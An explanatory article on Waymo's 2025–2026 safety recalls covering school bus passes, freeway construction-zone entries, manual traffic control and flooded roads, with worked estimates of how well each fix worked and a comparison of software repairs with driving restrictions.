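In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued past the bus's stop arm. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

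NHTSA was already investigating. A media report had shown a Waymo car pulling out of a side street, crossing in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turning left around it. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district recorded 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

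On 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after Waymo had finished the update, one of its cars passed a school bus loading students in Austin. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

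The recall had changed how the software weighed two duties. In January the car stopped correctly, but a human assistant gave it the wrong answer, so the update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented this pass. One remedy would be to keep the car stopped whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm, regardless of the assistant's answer.

Whether the defect returned therefore depends on how it is defined. Waymo's recall concerned cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on, which Waymo traced to one mechanism. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers any car that passes a bus that has its stop arm out or is loading or unloading, about to do so, or just finishing. NHTSA's definition is more useful for safety because a child crossing the road faces the same danger whatever caused the car to pass.

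### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the software update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential and has not found that the fix failed, according to a blog post based on the filing, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

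Most of the incidents came after the fix, but they did not necessarily become more frequent, because the period after the fix was much longer. Waymo deployed the faulty release widely in mid-September 2025, about nine school weeks before it finished the repair. About 35 more school weeks passed before NHTSA opened its query. If NHTSA's count covers all of these weeks, the weekly rate could have fallen by up to 74% after the fix, and most of the incidents would still have come after it.

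The fix looks less effective if the later incidents stopped at about the time the citations did. They would then have happened within about 15 school weeks, and the weekly rate could have fallen by at most 40%. Whatever Waymo changed around March would then probably have helped more than the update it had described in the recall.

Counting encounters would be much more informative than counting weeks. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. If, hypothetically, there were 20 failures in 10,000 encounters before the fix and 30 in 60,000 afterwards, most failures would have happened after the fix even though the failure rate had fallen by three quarters. The public does not have the real numbers, so it knows that the violations continued but not how much the update reduced them.

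### Thirteen entries into freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The following spring, its cars drove into closed construction zones 13 times on three days. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix, where the cars drove past signs closing the ramps to planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

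On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

Planning software typically compares possible paths by assigning a penalty to each risk, and it can choose the wrong path if it misjudges one of them. Suppose a truck brakes hard ahead of a car, and the next lane is closed off by a row of cones 30 metres apart. Staying in the lane might carry a penalty of 10 points. Moving into the next lane might carry 50 points if the software recognises the row as the edge of a closed lane, but only 4 if it treats the cones as separate objects with wide gaps between them. Because a car can pass through those gaps without touching anything, the software has to recognise that the cones together mark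 a closed lane as well as avoid hitting them.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. According to the amended version of 2 July, the update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo changed how it identified planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

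Slowing down is a useful second defence because it can protect workers even after the car has made an initial mistake, but it does not help if the software detects no sign of a construction zone.

Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated the whole driverless fleet by 29 June.

### Eleven more entries and a police traffic break

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, took these figures from the documents for a new recall, 26E086. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates three entries on Highway 101 to 5 November. These may be among the first eight, or either the 5 November or the 9 November date may be wrong.

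The June update therefore had not solved the problem, but the counts are too small to show whether it helped. The 13 spring entries happened on only three days, and several cars probably drove into the same closure, so the entries are closer to three independent failures than to 13. Waymo also wrote that it had considered "other events", so the spring list may be incomplete.

Even a summer without failures would have been weak evidence that the problem was fixed. Failures occurred on three days in about 26 weeks of freeway service, an average of 0.115 such days a week. If that rate had not changed, the chance of no failures in the 14 weeks between 25 June and 1 October would have been e^(−0.115 × 14), or about 20%.

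The day after three of the entries, a Waymo car tried to pass a California Highway Patrol traffic break on Interstate 280, according to Rivers. In a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The car moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

The traffic break had no cones or closure signs for the car to recognise. Software that treats a patrol car as one slow vehicle may search for a gap beside it, but a driver who understands the weaving knows that the gap is closed too. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police the first time one happened.

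The California DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, banning it from freeways, and announced the decision six days later. The agency cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite the company's earlier corrective actions and restrictions, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. It had already halted freeway rides in California once before in 2026, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

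Waymo filed the new recall on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, apparently its entire driverless fleet. At the end of the month, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

### How a car follows a person directing traffic

On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond to people directing traffic. Police in Austin had complained for years that driverless cars obeyed traffic lights instead of officers. To obey an officer, the software has to recognise that the person has authority, interpret the gesture and remember it.

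Recognising who has authority to direct traffic usually means combining several clues, since many people wear bright vests and some officers wear dark uniforms at night. The software can consider the person's clothing and position, any parked police cars, and whether other drivers are obeying. If one in 1,000 people standing in the road is directing traffic, the probability starts at 0.1%. A vest and a position in the middle of the intersection might be 200 times as common among people directing traffic as among others, which would raise the probability to about 17%. If other drivers also appear to be obeying, and this is 20 times as common when the person is directing traffic, the probability rises to 80%. This calculation assumes the clues are independent, which is not entirely true.

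How certain the car must be before obeying a signal depends on what the signal tells it to do. Wrongly obeying a prankster's signal to stop may hold up traffic for a few seconds, while wrongly obeying a signal to drive through a red light may cause a crash. An 80% probability that the car should obey could therefore be enough for it to stop, but not enough for it to drive through the light.

Software can read a gesture by locating a person's shoulders, elbows and wrists in each camera frame and classifying how they move over a second or two. A single frame is often ambiguous because a raised arm can mean "stop" or be the start of a wave. Distance makes this harder because a hand 20 centimetres wide spans about 0.3 degrees at 40 metres, or roughly nine pixels in a camera image with 32 pixels per degree.

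The software also has to determine whom a gesture is for. An officer may hold up one palm to the taxi while waving the cross street through with the other hand. If the software recognized the wave but took it as meant for the taxi, the taxi would drive into moving traffic. The direction of the officer's body and head helps show whom the gesture is for, as does the movement of other vehicles.

The software needs to retain an officer's instruction when a bus or truck blocks the car's view of the officer. If it treats the instruction as valid only while the officer is in view, the car goes back to following the traffic light as soon as the view is blocked. The car could then enter the intersection on a green light, against the officer's last signal.

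When a car loses sight of an officer directing traffic, it should remember a "stop" signal for longer than a "go" signal. Suppose the officer changes which street may go every 30 seconds on average, at random times. After three seconds out of sight, there is about a 10% chance that the instruction has changed, and after 15 seconds about 39%. An old "go" signal quickly becomes unsafe to follow, whereas following an old "stop" signal usually only causes a delay. The car should therefore keep obeying "stop" until it sees a new signal or has good evidence that the officer has left. It still needs some way to stop waiting, or it could sit at an empty intersection and block the next ambulance.

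### The manual traffic control recall

The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, these accounts suggest that the car recognised and obeyed the signal but did not retain it.

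A crash report filed with NHTSA describes a similar collision in Austin in May 2026. A Waymo car stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear, then drove in and hit a passenger car. The report lists a speed of 8 mph and no injuries. This collision may or may not be the one that led to the recall.

Waymo completed the update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall, and it is too early to tell whether the repair will last. The update was for intersections, so it may not help in a traffic break, where officers direct traffic with their vehicles. Whichever reported date for the Highway 101 entries is correct, the car on Interstate 280 tried to pass the police on or after the day Waymo finished the update.

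A good test would vary what hides the officer and for how long, and include signal changes while the officer is hidden. Replaying the original collision would show only that the car can now handle one obstruction at one intersection. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person directing traffic isn't a police officer, a problem that more memory would not solve.

### Why the failures came back

The freeway incidents best support the explanation that Waymo's repairs fitted known examples too closely. In April the cars missed signs on ramps, and Waymo improved their awareness of closures. In May they drove between cones, and Waymo changed how the software recognised and weighed construction zones. Closed lanes still caused problems in October. Each repair may have worked for the cases that prompted it but left other ways for the cars to get into the same kind of danger, as expected from the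 heavy-tail argument.

But the public accounts do not explain what caused the autumn entries, which Waymo attributes to "unusual circumstances". The cars may have again driven between cones because they gave too much weight to other hazards, in which case the June update did not fix the problem it was meant to fix and needs correcting. Or they may have entered through an unfamiliar arrangement of barriers, in which case the update may have been too narrow and the cars need a more general understanding of closures.

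New software can also create a failure the old version did not have, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. A company that tests a repair only against the original incidents would miss such a failure. It should repeat earlier tests with every release, including those where the right action is the opposite of what the latest repair encourages.

The freeway failures began when they did because Waymo had expanded where its cars could drive. California approved an expanded operational design domain for the company on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, and its freeway service was new that month. TNW argues that expansion was exposing edge cases faster than the software could handle them, but also notes that construction zones are common on American freeways. Expansion is a poor excuse for failing at something so common, since a company can test for it before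 opening the service.

Fleet growth explains less of what happened after the June update. The spring recall covered 3,871 vehicles and the November recall covered 4,488, 16% more, although the spring count included only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. Freeway mileage may have grown much faster than the number of cars, but Waymo has not published enough data to check. For school buses, the query covers slightly fewer vehicles than the original recall, so fleet growth is an even weaker explanation.

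Fleet growth could still offset a lower failure rate. Waymo reportedly plans a fleet of 20,000 cars, about 4.5 times the number in the November recalls. If each car drove as much as now, a repair that cut failures per mile by three quarters would leave the total slightly higher than before. Waymo would correctly report a large improvement per mile, but schools and road crews would not see fewer failures.

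Better reporting probably accounts for some of the school bus cases. After the Atlanta video and the federal investigation, districts had more reason to search their recordings for Waymo cars, and NHTSA asked the company for incidents going back three years. However, the bus in the January incident had cameras that automatically record vehicles passing its stop arms. If other Austin buses had them throughout the school year, the district could detect violations before the investigation began.

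For the freeway entries, better reporting is the weakest of the three explanations. Waymo can identify these entries from its own cars' data, and its safety committee was reviewing them in April. More public attention might lead to more videos, but it would not cause cars to enter closed lanes. The evidence fits the explanations that the repairs were too narrow and that the service had expanded into conditions it could not yet handle reliably. It is impossible to calculate how much each contributed without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly.

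### Repairing the software or restricting the cars

Restricting where the cars drive can be much faster than repairing them. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes these limits as an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles while Waymo developed a permanent one. NHTSA accepted that the cars had received the interim change but required an amended report describing the permanent remedy.

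| Problem | When restrictions began | When Waymo completed a software remedy |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | None listed in the recall filing | 56 days after the first known event |
| Flooded roads | Same day | Still in development when Waymo filed the recall |
| Freeway construction, spring 2026 | One day after the May entries | 42 days after the May entries |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | 41 days after the first date in the recall's count, by state order | Still in development on 30 November |

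In the school bus case, Waymo's engineers had found the cause by the end of October, but cars without the update were still receiving citations in mid-November. Keeping those cars off streets with bus stops during school pickup hours would have reduced the risk in the meantime, but it would also have left some passengers without a ride.

A ban on freeway driving almost eliminates the risk of entering a closed freeway lane, even if the software remains flawed. It also moves trips onto surface streets, which have more pedestrians and intersections, or to human drivers, who may be less safe. The federal crash comparisons leave out freeways, so they do not show which effect is larger. The argument for a ban is strongest where a single failure could put a car among road workers at freeway speed, even if the average crash rate is low.

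Restrictions work less well when nobody knows where the hazard will be. Waymo can map planned roadworks and use weather forecasts to avoid likely floods, but street fires and officers directing traffic are harder to predict. Handling them requires a software fix, or a car that can detect when it can't interpret a situation and stop where it won't cause harm.

The two approaches can also conflict. Hogan asks what happens if police send a robotaxi on a detour that leads onto a highway it is not allowed to use. Following the officer's directions would break the restriction, but refusing may block everyone behind the car. Software that enforces a restriction therefore needs an exception for emergencies, and the car needs to be able to drive well enough to get off the highway safely.

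A ban also stops the company from collecting the evidence it would need to get the ban lifted. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), California's order applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, so it appears to leave room for tests with a driver at the wheel. Waymo could run the new software past real closures and count how often the driver had to intervene. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 varied closures without a needed intervention would show that the failure rate was probably below one in 1,000. At 500 closures a week, that would take six weeks, provided Waymo did not change the software during that time.
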